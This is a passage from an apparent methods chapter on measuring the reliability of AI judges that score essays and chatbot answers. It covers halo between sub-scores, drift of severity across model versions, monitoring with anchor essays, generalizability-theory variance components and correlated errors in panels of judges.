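Sunkavalli registered a plan to compare the halo of AI judges with that of trained humans. The Portuguese essays had no identifiable human raters, so the human figures came from two sets of English essays on which trained raters had scored separate traits. On the Portuguese competencies, the judges' residual correlations averaged 0.26, ranging from 0.15 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 0.49 for Nova 2 Lite. The human raters' correlations ranged from 0.00 to 0.07 on one English set and were 0.26 on the other, averaging about 0.15. The difference was just over the 0.10 that the plan required.

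However, the AI judges and the humans had scored different essays, in different languages, on different criteria. Sunkavalli therefore had eleven AI judges score the same English essays on the same traits as the humans, and fitted a single model to the human and AI scores together for each set of essays.

| Residual correlation between traits | First English set | Second English set |
|---|---|---|
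| Two human raters, model fitted to humans only | 0.00 to 0.07 | 0.26 |
| Two human raters, model fitted to humans and AI judges | 0.36 and 0.47 | 0.53 and 0.59 |
| AI judges, model fitted to humans and AI judges | 0.07 to 0.36 (median 0.19) | 0.27 to 0.58 (median 0.37) |

The direction reversed. Most judges now had less halo than either human, and none had more than the worse of the two.

The first two rows use the same human scores, and only the model's estimates differ. As in the worked example, the likely reason is that with eleven AI judges and two humans in the model, the judges largely determine the estimated quality of each essay. If a human thinks better of an essay than the judges do, all of that person's trait scores will be above the prediction, and the method counts this as halo. When the model contains only the two humans, their own scores determine the prediction and much of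 the effect disappears.

The second comparison may therefore be unfair to the humans, although it fixed an obvious fault in the first. Sunkavalli considers the question open until someone registers and runs a comparison on the same essays and criteria. Sunkavalli also notes that the extra check was added in response to an outside review, after the first result was known, and might not have been added if the original hypothesis had clearly failed. A future plan would also need to fix the panel's membership in advance, perhaps by estimating quality from raters who are not being compared.

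The audit also tested a remedy. Six of the cheaper judges rescored 125 Portuguese essays with a separate call for each of the five competencies, so that a judge no longer wrote one score directly after another. The median residual correlation fell from 0.31 to 0.16, and five of the six judges improved. This comparison is easier to interpret because the models and essays stayed the same.

However, separate calls cost more, and a lower residual correlation doesn't guarantee more accurate sub-scores, because the independent noise in each call also lowers correlations. We would have to check the separate scores against a good measure of each competency to find out whether they are more accurate.

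### Whether separate scores carry separate information

In measurement, scores for different qualities have *discriminant validity* when they behave differently. Chehbouni and colleagues cite research in which language models conflated fluency with relevance, even though the prompt defined the two separately.

The same problem may affect AI judges of chatbot answers. *When Judgment Becomes Noise* (Feuer, Tseng and colleagues, 2025) examines Arena-Hard Auto, a benchmark of 500 difficult user requests. Four judges compared pairs of answers on correctness, completeness, safety, conciseness and style, then gave an overall verdict. Most pairs of criteria had rank correlations above 0.93. Feuer and colleagues conclude that the judges can't meaningfully tell the criteria apart.

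This conclusion goes further than the correlations allow, because a better model may well write answers that are more correct, more complete and better presented. Earlier evidence also suggests that the overlap is only partial. *Style Outweighs Substance* (2024) reported a factor analysis of 12,000 judgments by GPT-4o on the same benchmark. Correctness, completeness and style all loaded at about 0.8 on a single factor, so each was closely tied to one common dimension, but conciseness and safety loaded at only about 0.1 in either direction. An impression that spread to every score should have affected those two as well. The narrower concern is still serious, because a judge that does not separate style from correctness will be least useful when a well-presented answer is wrong.

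Feuer and colleagues also tested whether the five sub-scores explained each judge's own overall verdict, using regressions that allowed for curved effects and interactions. The regressions left 26 per cent of the variance in GPT-4o-mini's verdicts unexplained. For DeepSeek-R1-32B, they left 71 per cent unexplained with reasoning switched on and about 90 per cent with it off.

These figures point to a different problem from halo. If an overall impression were driving the sub-scores, the sub-scores should predict the overall verdict well. A judge whose verdicts are 90 per cent unexplained by its sub-scores is either using something outside the rubric or giving very noisy verdicts. Some of the noise may come from processing, because Feuer and colleagues recorded "no preference" whenever they couldn't extract an answer. Whatever the cause, a developer can't assume that a judge based its verdict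 on the rubric scores printed above it.

Scoring the criteria one at a time changed the raw scores considerably but didn't change the ranking of the models. Feuer and colleagues take this as evidence that joint scoring didn't cause the failures. The finding doesn't contradict Sunkavalli's result, though, because the scores for individual answers can become more distinct without changing the ranking of the models.

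In *Towards Self-Referential Analytic Assessment*, Bannò, Knill and Gales (2026) show how a judge can appear to assess separate qualities without doing so. They used 140 English essays, nearly all by Asian learners, which 80 trained raters had scored overall and on ten aspects. They kept only the 12 raters whose scores fitted a Rasch model on every aspect, and adjusted the average scores for rater severity. They then asked three models to score the essays, using a separate prompt for each score.

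GPT-4.1's scores for language complexity had a rank correlation of 0.85 with the human reference for complexity. When the model was asked only for an overall score, that score had a correlation of 0.93 with the same reference. For the writer's willingness to communicate, the correlation rose from 0.34 to 0.91. A single human rater's overall score also predicted each of these references slightly better than the same rater's score for the aspect itself. A judge could therefore ignore the criteria, repeat one overall score ten times, and still pass a validation that relies on correlations.

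Part of the explanation is that the human references barely differ from each other. The overall reference correlated at 0.98 to 0.99 with the three aspects for which Bannò and colleagues report figures. The raters were told to score each essay as a whole before scoring the aspects, which may have encouraged halo. Averaging the scores of 12 raters and correcting for severity would not remove any halo they shared, so a judge that separated the aspects better than the raters did might be rated lower for it.

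Bannò and colleagues tested whether a judge could find the strong and weak points within one essay. They put the scores for all ten aspects on a common scale and subtracted each essay's average to remove the effect of its overall quality. An aspect counted as a weakness or a strength if its adjusted score was unusually far below or above zero. They scored the judges with a measure that penalises false alarms more than misses. A perfect score is 100, and flagging every aspect gives about 12.

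| Rater | Finding weaknesses | Finding strengths |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 33.7 | 32.0 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 30.9 | 35.6 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 28.3 | 31.8 |
| One human | 31.4 | 34.6 |

All of them did better than chance, so the sub-scores carry some separate information, but none did well. Bannò and colleagues conclude that models tend to be better at finding weaknesses and humans at finding strengths. The averages only weakly support this, because just one model beat the human on weaknesses and Llama beat the human on strengths. The differences between aspects were larger. GPT-4.1 scored 74 for recognising unusually complex language, against 42 for a human, but only 16 for noticing a lack of willingness to communicate, against 33 for the human. On average, two humans together outperformed every model.

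### When halo matters

Agreement on total scores can't reveal halo. If one rater gives an essay 6, 4 and 2 on three criteria and another gives it 4, 4 and 4, both totals are 12, but only the first rater's scores show the pupil what to work on. Even agreement on each criterion may not reveal it. In Sunkavalli's audit, Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 4 Maverick had the same weighted kappa, 0.38, averaged over the five competencies, but their residual correlations were 0.38 and 0.16.

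Halo does little harm if work only needs to be ranked by overall quality and the general impression is accurate. But it may harm even an overall ranking if the impression comes from something irrelevant, such as length or polish, because the error shifts every sub-score in the same direction and doesn't cancel in the total.

Halo also makes a total look better supported than it is. If k sub-scores have errors of equal variance σ², and any two errors correlate at r, the error variance of their average is:

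σ² × (1 + (k − 1)r) / k

If five sub-scores have independent errors, each with variance σ², the error variance of their average is 0.2σ². If we instead treat the judges' average residual correlation of 0.26 as the correlation between the sub-scores' errors, the variance is about 0.41σ², so averaging the five scores reduces error only about as much as averaging two or three independent ones would.

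Halo in the sub-scores becomes a problem when somebody acts on them. A teacher may use them to choose what a pupil should practise, an exam may require a minimum on every criterion, or a developer may train a model to improve its correctness without changing its style. In the last case, a judge affected by halo could give the model higher correctness scores for better style, and the scores would rise as expected even if its correctness had not improved.

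## Drift

A severity estimate applies only to the period in which the rater produced the scores. Drift between occasions, or between versions of a model, can make the estimate wrong. A marker can become less consistent as well as stricter or more lenient. In the earlier example, the essays had a true-score variance of 3 and an error variance of 1, so reliability was 0.75. If a tired marker's error variance doubles to 2, reliability falls to 0.60, even though the average mark stays the same.

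Drift is hardest to notice when it affects a whole group. Suppose markers A and B differ in severity by half a point in May, and both become one point stricter by June. They still differ by half a point, and unless some scores hit the bottom of the scale, their exact agreement, correlation and kappa won't change either.

The many-facet Rasch model doesn't by itself detect drift shared by a whole group of markers. If an analyst fits it separately each month and sets the markers' average severity to zero, a group that has become one logit stricter will look like an unchanged group whose pupils have become one logit weaker. To detect group drift, we need something from outside the current round of marking, such as old essays or fixed expert scores.

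### Human markers over days and years

A rater's severity can change within a single marking period. In *The stability of rater severity in large-scale assessment programs*, Congdon and McQueen (2000) followed 16 trained raters who marked the writing of 8,285 primary school pupils over seven days. Two raters marked each piece, and at the end the raters re-marked work from the first day. Ten of the 16 were significantly more or less severe on the last day than on the first. Congdon and McQueen concluded that a single severity estimate for the whole period was a doubtful basis for adjusting pupils' scores.

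Individual markers can drift without moving the group's average. Leckie and Baird (2011), in *Rater effects on essay scoring*, found no significant overall drift among markers of England's 2008 national writing test for 14-year-olds, but individual markers' severity was unstable over time.

A report commissioned from the University of Bristol, *Changes in the severity of marking* (2009), compares markers' scores on the same test with "true" marks set by an expert panel. At the first check, experienced markers were 0.4 of a mark too strict on the shorter writing task, and new markers were 0.9 too strict. By the fifth check, experienced markers had become more lenient by a quarter of a mark and new markers by half a mark, which brought both groups closer to the panel. Most other changes were not significant. These figures may understate drift in ordinary marking, because the markers knew which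 work was a check and could lose their jobs if they did badly.

Over longer periods, a rater's past severity becomes a poor guide to their future severity. *The longitudinal stability of rating characteristics in an EFL examination* (2020) covers the writing section of a national exam in English as a foreign language from 2002 to 2014. Individual raters' severity and consistency changed so much that predicting them from one year to the next was difficult, though not impossible.

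This instability limits the usefulness of statistical corrections for severity. *An Examination of Rater Drift Within a Generalizability Theory Framework* (Harik, Clauser and colleagues, 2009) analyzed ratings from the clinical skills part of the US medical licensing exam. Adjustments based on raters' severity at one time could lose much of their value over several months, and in some cases they made scores worse. If a rater is two points too strict in January, adding two points to each score corrects the error. If the same rater is only half a point too strict by June, the old correction makes every score one and a half points too high. The correction increases the error once the rater's severity falls below half its original level.

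Drift doesn't always affect candidates much. Measurement Inc.'s *A New Study Examines Longitudinal Scoring Stability in a Large-Scale Assessment Program* describes how markers scored responses that experts had also scored, over three rounds of a school test. The markers were fairly stable in mathematics and became slightly stricter on short English answers. On essays, they became stricter on some traits and more lenient on others. The cumulative effect was less than one point on scales 432 to 582 points wide.

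### Seeded papers and old papers

Testing programmes monitor individual markers by hiding papers already scored by experts among the papers they are marking. The Center for Assessment's *Understanding and Mitigating Rater Inaccuracies in Educational Assessment Scoring* describes how programmes compare the marker's scores on these seeded papers with the experts' scores. They may then retrain the marker, have others rescore the marker's work, or dismiss the marker. Because the experts' scores stay fixed, seeded papers can also reveal drift across the whole group.

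The US National Center for Education Statistics checks the marking of the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), which tracks pupils' performance over time, in several ways. For a large assessment, second markers rescore about 5 per cent of the answers to a question. Supervisors also review about 5 per cent of each marker's output. These checks can miss drift shared by the whole group of current markers, because the second markers belong to that group and the supervisors may have drifted with it. NAEP therefore also uses *trend scoring*, in which current markers rescore answers from an earlier assessment and analysts compare the new scores with the original ones.

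For questions with two or three score points, NCES wants agreement between the old and new scores to be within 8 per cent of the agreement between markers in the earlier year. For questions with four to six points, the tolerance is 10 per cent. Analysts also need to test whether the average scores differ, because agreement alone doesn't show whether the new markers are stricter.

The usual test for drift is a paired t-test, but it can find drift where there is none. This happens when a programme chooses old answers by their original scores, for example by taking equal numbers of high and low ones. Suppose markers pass or fail each answer to a question, a fifth of the answers deserve a pass, and every marker in both years gets one decision in ten wrong. Of 1,000 answers, the first-year markers will pass 260, including 80 that should have failed, and fail 740, including only 20 that should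 have passed.

If the programme then has new markers rescore 100 of the passes and 100 of the fails, they will pass only about 78 of the 200. A paired t-test would give a t of about −3.4, which would look like strong evidence that marking had become stricter, although nobody's standards had changed. The new markers would pass fewer answers because the old passes contained more mistakes than the old fails. A random sample of all the old answers would avoid this bias.

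*Investigating Constructed-Response Scoring Over Time* (Donoghue, McClellan and Hess, 2022) shows that such sampling can also distort the rate of exact agreement. *Using Ordinal Rescore Measures to Monitor Rater Drift* (Donoghue and Sgammato, 2025) compares the new scores with second scores from the original year, separately for each original score. In the example, second markers in the first year would pass about 65 per cent of the answers that the first marker had passed. If the new markers also pass 65 per cent of them, there is no sign of drift. In a large simulation, only this kind of comparison worked.

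When trend scoring finds drift, the programme can re-equate the test by adjusting the link between the two years' scales for the change in marking. *The Effect of Year-to-Year Rater Variation on IRT Linking* describes a state reading and writing assessment for which the researchers had the first year's test rescored and used the results to adjust the second year's scores. The adjustment changed some pupils' proficiency classifications. If the marking of a question has changed a lot, a programme may treat that question as a different one in the second year or leave it out.

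### Why an AI judge changes

A language model doesn't get tired, and if every essay goes to it in a fresh call, it doesn't learn from the essays it has scored. Its scores vary between runs, but a lasting change must come from a change to the system. There are three main causes:

- A new model version has different weights, the numbers that a model learns in training.
- A provider may change the serving system, for example by storing the same weights at lower precision or by processing requests in different batches. The model's name often stays the same.
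- A developer may edit the prompt or rubric, sometimes without thinking of the edit as a change to the judge.

Editing the rubric can change an AI judge's scores as much as switching to a new model. Sunkavalli had eleven judges give 125 of the Portuguese essays one overall score instead of five competency scores. Some judges became stricter and others more lenient, and their scores shifted by up to 0.79 standard deviations of the human scores, or roughly 140 points out of 1,000.

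Separating a change in a model's weights from a change in the system that serves it is harder. Sunkavalli reached all the judges through one hosted platform, where some model names could point to different versions over time. The audit's comparisons between versions therefore include any differences in how the platform ran them. To isolate the serving system, a developer could run identical copies of an open-weight model on both systems with the same prompt.

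Sunkavalli also had the judges score the same twelve essays at three points during the study, using temperature 0, which removes most of the randomness from a model's answers. A change in scores with the same prompt and model name would probably have meant that the provider had changed something. The check revealed that Claude Sonnet 4 had become unavailable, because all twelve requests were refused, but a refusal is much easier to notice than a slight change in strictness.

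### Five version changes

Sunkavalli compared five pairs of models on the 977 Portuguese essays. Four pairs were successive versions within a family. The fifth pair was Llama 3.3 and Llama 4, which is a new generation. A positive shift means the newer model gave higher scores.

| Change of judge | Shift in average score, in points of 1,000 | Change in weighted kappa (90% interval) |
|---|---|---|
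| Claude Sonnet 4 to 4.5 | +45 | +0.025 to +0.059 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 | −133 | −0.128 to −0.090 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.6 | −19 | −0.021 to −0.001 |
| Nova Lite to Nova 2 Lite | +125 | +0.122 to +0.172 |
| Llama 3.3 70B to Llama 4 Maverick | −71 | −0.013 to +0.030 |

To test whether these shifts could be due to chance, Sunkavalli took the difference between the two versions' scores for each essay and randomly flipped its sign. Repeating this many times showed how large an average difference would arise if neither version were stricter. All five shifts exceeded a threshold that at least one of the five pairs would cross by chance only 1 per cent of the time.

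The shifts had no consistent direction, even within one model family. Claude Sonnet became more lenient with one update and much stricter with the next, so a developer can't use the effect of one update to predict the effect of the next.

Sunkavalli predicted that version changes would shift severity while agreement with human scores stayed flat. Agreement counted as flat if the change in weighted kappa was within 0.02 of zero with enough certainty. None of the five pairs passed that test, and in four the interval for the change excluded zero, so the prediction failed.

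The exception shows how kappa can stay the same when severity changes. Llama 3.3 70B was more lenient than the humans and Llama 4 Maverick was stricter, but they were about equally far from the human average, and their kappas were the same. In the other four cases, kappa rose when the new version moved closer to the human average and fell when it moved away.

The prediction would have looked much better if Sunkavalli had used correlation. None of the judges' correlations with the human scores changed by more than about 0.03. With the update to Claude Sonnet 4.6, the correlation rose from 0.51 to 0.53, while the scores fell by 133 points. A developer who tracked only correlation might have considered the update a small improvement.

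Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, found much less change between releases. They tested four successive models from the Chinese company MiniMax as judges of paired answers. On three datasets, accuracy never differed by more than 0.022 between neighbouring releases, and none of the nine differences was significant. This is consistent with the essay audit, because a judge that becomes stricter with both answers by the same amount will still choose the same winner. Individual verdicts could also have changed with little effect on accuracy, if a new release corrected some mistakes and made about as many new ones.

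### Monitoring a judge with anchor essays

A developer can test for a change in severity with an anchor set, a fixed collection of work that every version of the judge scores. For finding a change between versions, the procedure doesn't need human scores:

1. Choose m essays similar to the ones the judge will normally score, and keep them fixed.
2. Have the old and new versions score all of them with the same prompt and settings.
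3. For each essay, subtract the old version's score from the new version's.
4. Calculate the average difference d and the standard deviation s of the differences.
5. Calculate t = d / (s / √m), and investigate if t is too far from zero to be due to chance. With 20 essays and a false-alarm rate of 5 per cent, the limit is about 2.09 in either direction.

Sunkavalli tried the procedure on the five version changes, averaging three scores per essay from each version. With 20 essays, it detected four of the five shifts at least 86 per cent of the time. When the version had not changed, it gave a false alarm 4 to 6 per cent of the time.

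Detecting the 19-point shift between the two versions of Claude Opus required about 100 essays. The standard deviation of the differences ranged from 47 to 104 points across the five pairs. Even with the lowest standard deviation, the standard error for 20 essays is 47/√20, or 10.5 points, so a 19-point shift gives a typical t of only 1.8. With 100 essays, the standard error falls to 4.7 points and the typical t rises to 4. In general, detecting a shift half as large requires four times as many essays.

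A shift of 19 points is about 4 points on each competency, or a tenth of one scoring step. That may not matter for feedback to pupils, but it could distort a comparison between two years' averages.

Monitoring weighted kappa is less efficient. With about the same rate of false alarms, it detected the 133-point shift in Claude Sonnet 77 per cent of the time with 20 essays and 93 per cent with 50. It also requires human scores for the anchor essays, and it doesn't measure a shift's direction or size, which a developer needs to correct the shift.

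The t-test compares averages, so it can miss a change in centrality. Developers should also compare the spread of the two versions' scores on the anchors.

The anchor essays also need to resemble the work the judge will score. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was much stricter than version 4.5 on the Portuguese essays but slightly more lenient on average on the English ones. On the English essays, version 4.5's average was below the human scores by 21.7 per cent of the score range, and version 4.6's by 18.4 per cent. Someone monitoring only English essays could have missed the change on the Portuguese ones or mistaken its direction. The two sets also differed in rubric and type of writing, so language may not explain the difference.

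The sampling problem from trend scoring can arise here too. If a developer chooses anchor essays because the old version gave them especially high or low scores, and then reuses those scores in the comparison, some of the apparent shift may be random error. The developer can avoid this by having the old version score them again, if that version is still available.

### False trends

Suppose a school system uses Claude Sonnet 4.5 to score essays one year and Sonnet 4.6 the next, and the pupils write equally well in both years. If the scores shifted as they did in the audit, the average would fall by 133 points, or 0.74 standard deviations of the human scores. Anyone who didn't know about the update could easily mistake the drop for a serious decline in writing.

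Sunkavalli simulated this case and corrected each version's average using 100 anchor essays with human scores. Across many simulated deployments, this reduced the false decline to an average of 0.1 points. But a school system would make this correction only once, with one set of anchors. The error in a single deployment had a standard deviation of 6.6 points, so a false rise or fall of up to about 13 points would still be common.

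Using the same anchor essays for both versions makes the comparison between years more precise. Both corrections include the same human average, which cancels when we subtract one from the other, leaving only the difference between the versions. So an error in the human scores doesn't affect the trend, although it affects how closely either year's scores match the human scale.

The developer needs the old version's scores on the anchors, either saved earlier or collected while that version is still available. Because a provider can withdraw a model without much warning, as happened with Claude Sonnet 4, it is safer to run each judge on the anchor set when the judge first goes into use, with its exact prompt and settings, and save the scores.

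### When the human labels move

Many developers keep checking an AI judge against new human labels. If the gap between the two widens, the judge may have drifted, the human markers may have changed, or the new work may be of a kind on which the judge and the markers disagree more.

A developer can distinguish these explanations by having old work rescored. Suppose in the first year, human markers give a random sample of essays an average score of 600 and the judge averages 580 on the same essays, a gap of 20 points. In the second year, the gap on new essays is 60 points. The developer then has the current markers and judge rescore the first year's essays.

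| Human average on the old essays | Judge's average on the old essays | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| 640 | 580 | The human markers have become 40 points more lenient |
| 600 | 540 | The judge has become 40 points stricter |
| 600 | 580 | Neither has changed on the old essays, but they disagree more about the new ones |

The AI judge and the human raters may also have both changed by different amounts, and the rescored averages estimate each change. If both had become 40 points stricter, the gap between them would have stayed the same, and checks against new human labels would have missed the change.

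For a fair comparison, the markers shouldn't see the old scores or know which essays are old, so programmes can mix the old essays with current ones. Human rescoring also needs enough essays and markers, since a few unusually strict markers could make it look as if the whole group had changed.

If the human markers have drifted, the developer still has to decide which standard to use. Calibrating the judge to the original scores keeps results comparable over time, but the original scores aren't necessarily better. In England's 2008 writing test, the markers who became more lenient on the shorter task moved closer to the expert panel's marks.

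## How far a score holds under other raters, prompts and models

An essay's score might have been different if the AI judge had scored it on another date, used another model, received differently worded instructions, or simply run a second time. The classical model, X = T + E, treats an observed score as a true score plus error, and puts all of these effects into the single error term. Generalizability theory splits the error into parts and estimates the size of each. Lee Cronbach and colleagues set out the theory in a 1972 book, and Robert Brennan treated it at length in a 2001 textbook.

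### Objects, facets and universes

The analyst begins with three decisions:

- The *object of measurement* is whatever the scores should tell apart, such as pupils' essays.
- The *facets* are the conditions that could vary, such as the model, the wording of the prompt and the run.
- The *universe* is the set of conditions that would have been equally acceptable. It might include every capable model and every faithful wording of one scoring guide. A wording that adds a new criterion falls outside it, because it measures something else.

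An object's average over the whole universe is its *universe score*, which takes the place of the true score.

The analysis starts with a *generalizability study*, in which raters score the same work under many combinations of conditions and the analyst estimates a variance component for each facet and each combination of facets. The analyst then uses those components in a *decision study* to predict the reliability of other designs, including untried ones.

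Kishore (2026), in *How many prompts, models, and runs?*, works through a simulated example in which 120 learners of English each write to a professor to ask for more time. Three models score every request from 0 to 5, using four wordings of the same scoring guide and five runs of each combination, for 7,200 scores in total. Kishore generated the scores from chosen variances, so they illustrate the method but are not evidence about real models.

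| Component | What it captures | Variance |
|---|---|---|
| Response (p) | Differences between the responses' universe scores | 1.089 |
| Prompt (q) | Some wordings produce lower scores overall | 0.053 |
| Model (m) | Some models are stricter overall | 0.077 |
| Response × prompt (pq) | Different wordings favour different responses | 0.052 |
| Response × model (pm) | Different models favour different responses | 0.154 |
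| Prompt × model (qm) | A wording makes some models stricter than others | 0.009 |
| Response × prompt × model (pqm) | A particular pairing of wording and model favours particular responses | 0.072 |
| Run (e) | Differences between runs, and anything unexplained | 0.108 |

If one model scores every response half a point lower than the other models do, it adds to the model variance component. If it is stricter only with blunt requests, it adds to the response × model component, and the ranking of the responses can change.

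For a design that averages over Q prompts, M models and R runs of each combination, there are two kinds of error variance. The letters stand for the components in the table:

relative error = pq/Q + pm/M + pqm/(QM) + e/(QMR)

absolute error = relative error + q/Q + m/M + qm/(QM)

Relative error includes only variation that can change the order of the responses, so it applies when we use the scores to rank responses or correlate them with something else. Absolute error also includes anything that moves all the scores up or down together, so it applies when the level of a score matters, as with a pass mark or a comparison with a study that used other prompts. It also applies to ranking if different models score different responses.

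Each kind of error has its own reliability coefficient:

generalizability = p / (p + relative error)

dependability = p / (p + absolute error)

### From 0.93 to 0.74

A researcher who used one model and one prompt might check the scores by running them again. In Kishore's data, the five runs of each configuration agreed very well, with a median Krippendorff's alpha of 0.93. The components explain why. Because every run has the same prompt and model, any preference that this pairing has for particular responses appears each time, and the check treats it as a real difference between responses:

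(1.089 + 0.052 + 0.154 + 0.072) / (1.089 + 0.052 + 0.154 + 0.072 + 0.108) = 1.367 / 1.475 = 0.93

If we want the scores to hold for other prompts and models too, only the response component counts as true variance. The denominator stays the same, so the coefficient falls to 1.089/1.475, or 0.74. Dependability is lower still, at 0.67.

Averaging five runs reduces only the last component of the relative error. The error becomes 0.052 + 0.154 + 0.072 + 0.108/5 = 0.300, and generalizability rises to 1.089/(1.089 + 0.300), or 0.78. With unlimited runs it would reach only 0.80.

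Using two prompts and two models shrinks every component of the error. The relative error is 0.052/2 + 0.154/2 + 0.072/4 + 0.108/4 = 0.148, which gives a generalizability of 1.089/1.237, or 0.88. This design uses four calls per response instead of five.

| Prompts × models × runs | Calls per response | Generalizability | Dependability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 × 1 × 1 | 1 | 0.74 | 0.67 |
| 1 × 1 × 5 | 5 | 0.78 | 0.71 |
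| 4 × 1 × 1 | 4 | 0.84 | 0.78 |
| 1 × 3 × 1 | 3 | 0.87 | 0.82 |
| 2 × 2 × 1 | 4 | 0.88 | 0.84 |
| 4 × 3 × 1 | 12 | 0.93 | 0.90 |

Reporting these predictions to two decimal places overstates their precision. The study included only three models, so the 95 per cent interval for the model component is wide, from 0.020 to 4.136. The interval for the response × model component is much narrower, from 0.126 to 0.191, because it draws on all 120 responses. The generalizability figures are therefore more trustworthy than the dependability figures.

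### Fixed and random models

So far the three models have been *random*, meaning that they stand for a wider pool that the researcher might have used. If the researcher cares only about these three, the models are *fixed*. Their average tendency to score certain responses higher then counts as part of what the scores are meant to measure.

In the design with four prompts, three models and one run, treating the models as fixed moves 0.154/3, or 0.051, of the variance from the error to the universe score. The universe-score variance rises to 1.140 and the relative error variance falls to 0.028, so generalizability rises from 0.93 to 0.98. The scores haven't changed, and the higher figure supports only a narrower claim about how these three models rate the responses, rather than how any capable model would.

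A study can reasonably treat its raters as either fixed or random. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, treats judges as fixed because developers usually pick them deliberately and don't want to generalise to a population of models. *Exploring LLM Autoscoring Reliability in Large-Scale Writing Assessments Using Generalizability Theory* (2025) treats its two human and seven AI raters as random because the aim is to generalise beyond them. But it treats the two types of writing task as fixed, since every version of the test would include both.

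I would be wary of treating a commercial model as fixed in any project that will outlast it. Once the provider withdraws the model, the developer must replace it, and a coefficient calculated for a fixed panel no longer applies.

### Components from real essays

Sunkavalli estimated variance components for the 977 Portuguese essays that twelve judges had each scored three times:

| Component | Share of variance |
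|---|---|
| Essay, among essays on the same question | 56.7% |
| Judge | 16.7% |
| Judge × essay | 14.3% |
| Run | 7.8% |
| Essay question | 3.5% |
| Judge × essay question | 1.0% |

The judges' overall strictness accounts for a much larger share of the variance here than in Kishore's simulation, where it accounted for 4.8 per cent. Absolute error is therefore the greater problem. We can use the variance components to predict the reliability of other designs if we treat essays on the same question as the objects of measurement and the twelve judges as a sample from a wider pool.

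| Design | Generalizability | Dependability |
|---|---|---|
| One judge, one run | 0.72 | 0.59 |
| One judge, three runs | 0.77 | 0.62 |
| Three judges, one run each | 0.88 | 0.81 |

Calling three different judges once each is far more useful than calling the same judge three times. The main scoring used only one wording of the instructions, so the components don't measure what another wording would have added.

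Sunkavalli also asked how consistently each judge would rescore the same essays. Nine of the twelve reached a dependability of 0.80 with a single run, and the other three needed two. Depending on the judge, between 38 and 100 per cent of the variance between runs was avoidable, because it came from using a temperature of 0.7 instead of 0.

But this consistency didn't make the judges accurate. On three of the four sets of English essays, even the best judge was further from the human scores than the two trained humans were from each other. On one set, the best judge was typically 3.54 points from the human scores, while the two humans were typically 1.88 points apart. Averaging more runs could not have closed such gaps, because it doesn't change a judge's strictness or its bias toward particular essays.

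### When the object is an average or a system

The same scores can have different sources of error depending on what they are used to measure. Suppose a developer wants to know what share of a chatbot's answers are safe. The developer is estimating a single average, so differences between the test questions, which were signal when we compared essays, are now a source of error, because a different sample of questions would have given a different average.

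Messing examined such an average using 141 answers from a safety benchmark and three AI judges. Differences between the judges accounted for 43.8 per cent of its error variance, and their disagreements about particular answers for another 16.7 per cent. Prompt wording contributed less than 0.5 per cent by itself, but wordings that affected the judges differently added 12.4 per cent. Using three judges and three wordings instead of one of each would cut the standard error by 49 per cent, at nine times the cost. The largest design, with five wordings, three judges and eight runs, would cost 120 times as much as the original design and cut the standard error by only another 5 per cent.

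Developers often want to compare several systems instead. Anand (2026), in *Ask Which, Not How Good*, treats the system as the object and the test questions, or items, as a facet. If every judge scores every system on the same items, a judge's overall strictness cancels out of the comparison, and so does the difficulty of the items. Relative error then has four parts, where s stands for system, i for item, j for judge and e for run:

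relative error = si/I + sj/J + sij/(IJ) + e/(IJR)

I, J and R are the numbers of items, judges and runs. The second part, sj/J, is the judges' preference for particular systems, and it doesn't contain I. If two chatbots are equally good but the judge gives one of them 0.3 points more on average, the expected gap is 0.3 points after 50 items and still 0.3 after 50,000. As the number of items grows, the generalizability of scores from a single judge approaches a ceiling:

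ceiling = s / (s + sj)

The ceiling depends on which judges a developer would consider. Anand had nine judges score 42 systems from 0 to 5 on questions from MT-Bench, and the ceiling was 0.60. The nine included a deliberately weak model, an outdated one and a second copy of one of the others. With only the six current models, the ceiling rose to 0.798, just below the usual target of 0.8. Reaching that target with 30 items took five judges. On three other sets of questions, the ceiling for the six was between 0.83 and 0.93, so one judge could be enough.

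How the judges were asked mattered at least as much. Replacing Anand's general scoring guide with MT-Bench's own instructions, scale and reference answers raised the ceiling from 0.62 to 0.80 on the same MT-Bench questions. Asking judges which of two answers was better raised it to 0.99 in a smaller experiment with 11 systems. But a system's answer won 8.6 percentage points more often when it came first, so a developer who compares pairs needs to present each pair in both orders.

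Human raters have the same ceiling problem, and Anand found that theirs was worse. In the SummEval collection of news summaries, the variance in experts' preferences for particular systems was 0.34 times the real variance between systems, compared with 0.07 to 0.13 times for AI judges. These figures come from one criterion in one rather old collection, which may favour the AI judges.

Since more items don't help, a developer needs more judges, but not every judge has to score every answer. In *CyclicJudge*, Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues (2026) rotated five judges through MT-Bench answers so that each scored an equal share. They compared this with using one judge throughout, with five calls per question in both cases. The single judge disagreed with the full panel about which of five models was best 51 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent for the rotating judges. Because the full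 panel was the standard, the test could not detect a bias shared by all five judges.

### Judges that make the same mistakes

Averaging k judges divides their error variance by k only if their errors are independent. If any two judges' errors correlate at r, the formula for correlated sub-scores in the discussion of halo applies to them too, and k judges are worth only this many independent ones:

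effective number = k / (1 + (k − 1)r)

However many judges we add, the effective number can't exceed 1/r.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) had nine models from seven families decide whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. The models judged 1,000 pairs of sentences, and the correct answer for each was the majority verdict of 100 people. The models' errors correlated at 0.391 on average, so the panel was worth 9/(1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2 independent judges. Adding judges whose errors were equally correlated could not raise that number above 2.6. All nine models were wrong on 51 pairs, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such pair.

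The panel's majority vote was correct for 72.0 per cent of the pairs, and the best single judge for 71.8 per cent. On two other datasets, the best judge beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 percentage points. This comparison is a little unfair to panels, because Kohli identified the best judge from the same pairs, whereas a developer would have to choose one in advance. The nine judges averaged 67.5 per cent on the first dataset, so the panel still did better there than a judge picked at random would on average.

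People disagreed about many of these pairs, so some of the judges' shared errors may come from the difficulty of the pairs rather than from shared faults. Kohli allowed for this by estimating each judge's error rate separately for pairs with low, medium and high human disagreement. Independent judges with those error rates would have been right about 94 per cent of the time, compared with 72 per cent for the panel. Shared difficulty, measured this way, explained only 7 per cent of that gap, or 14 per cent with a finer division of the pairs.

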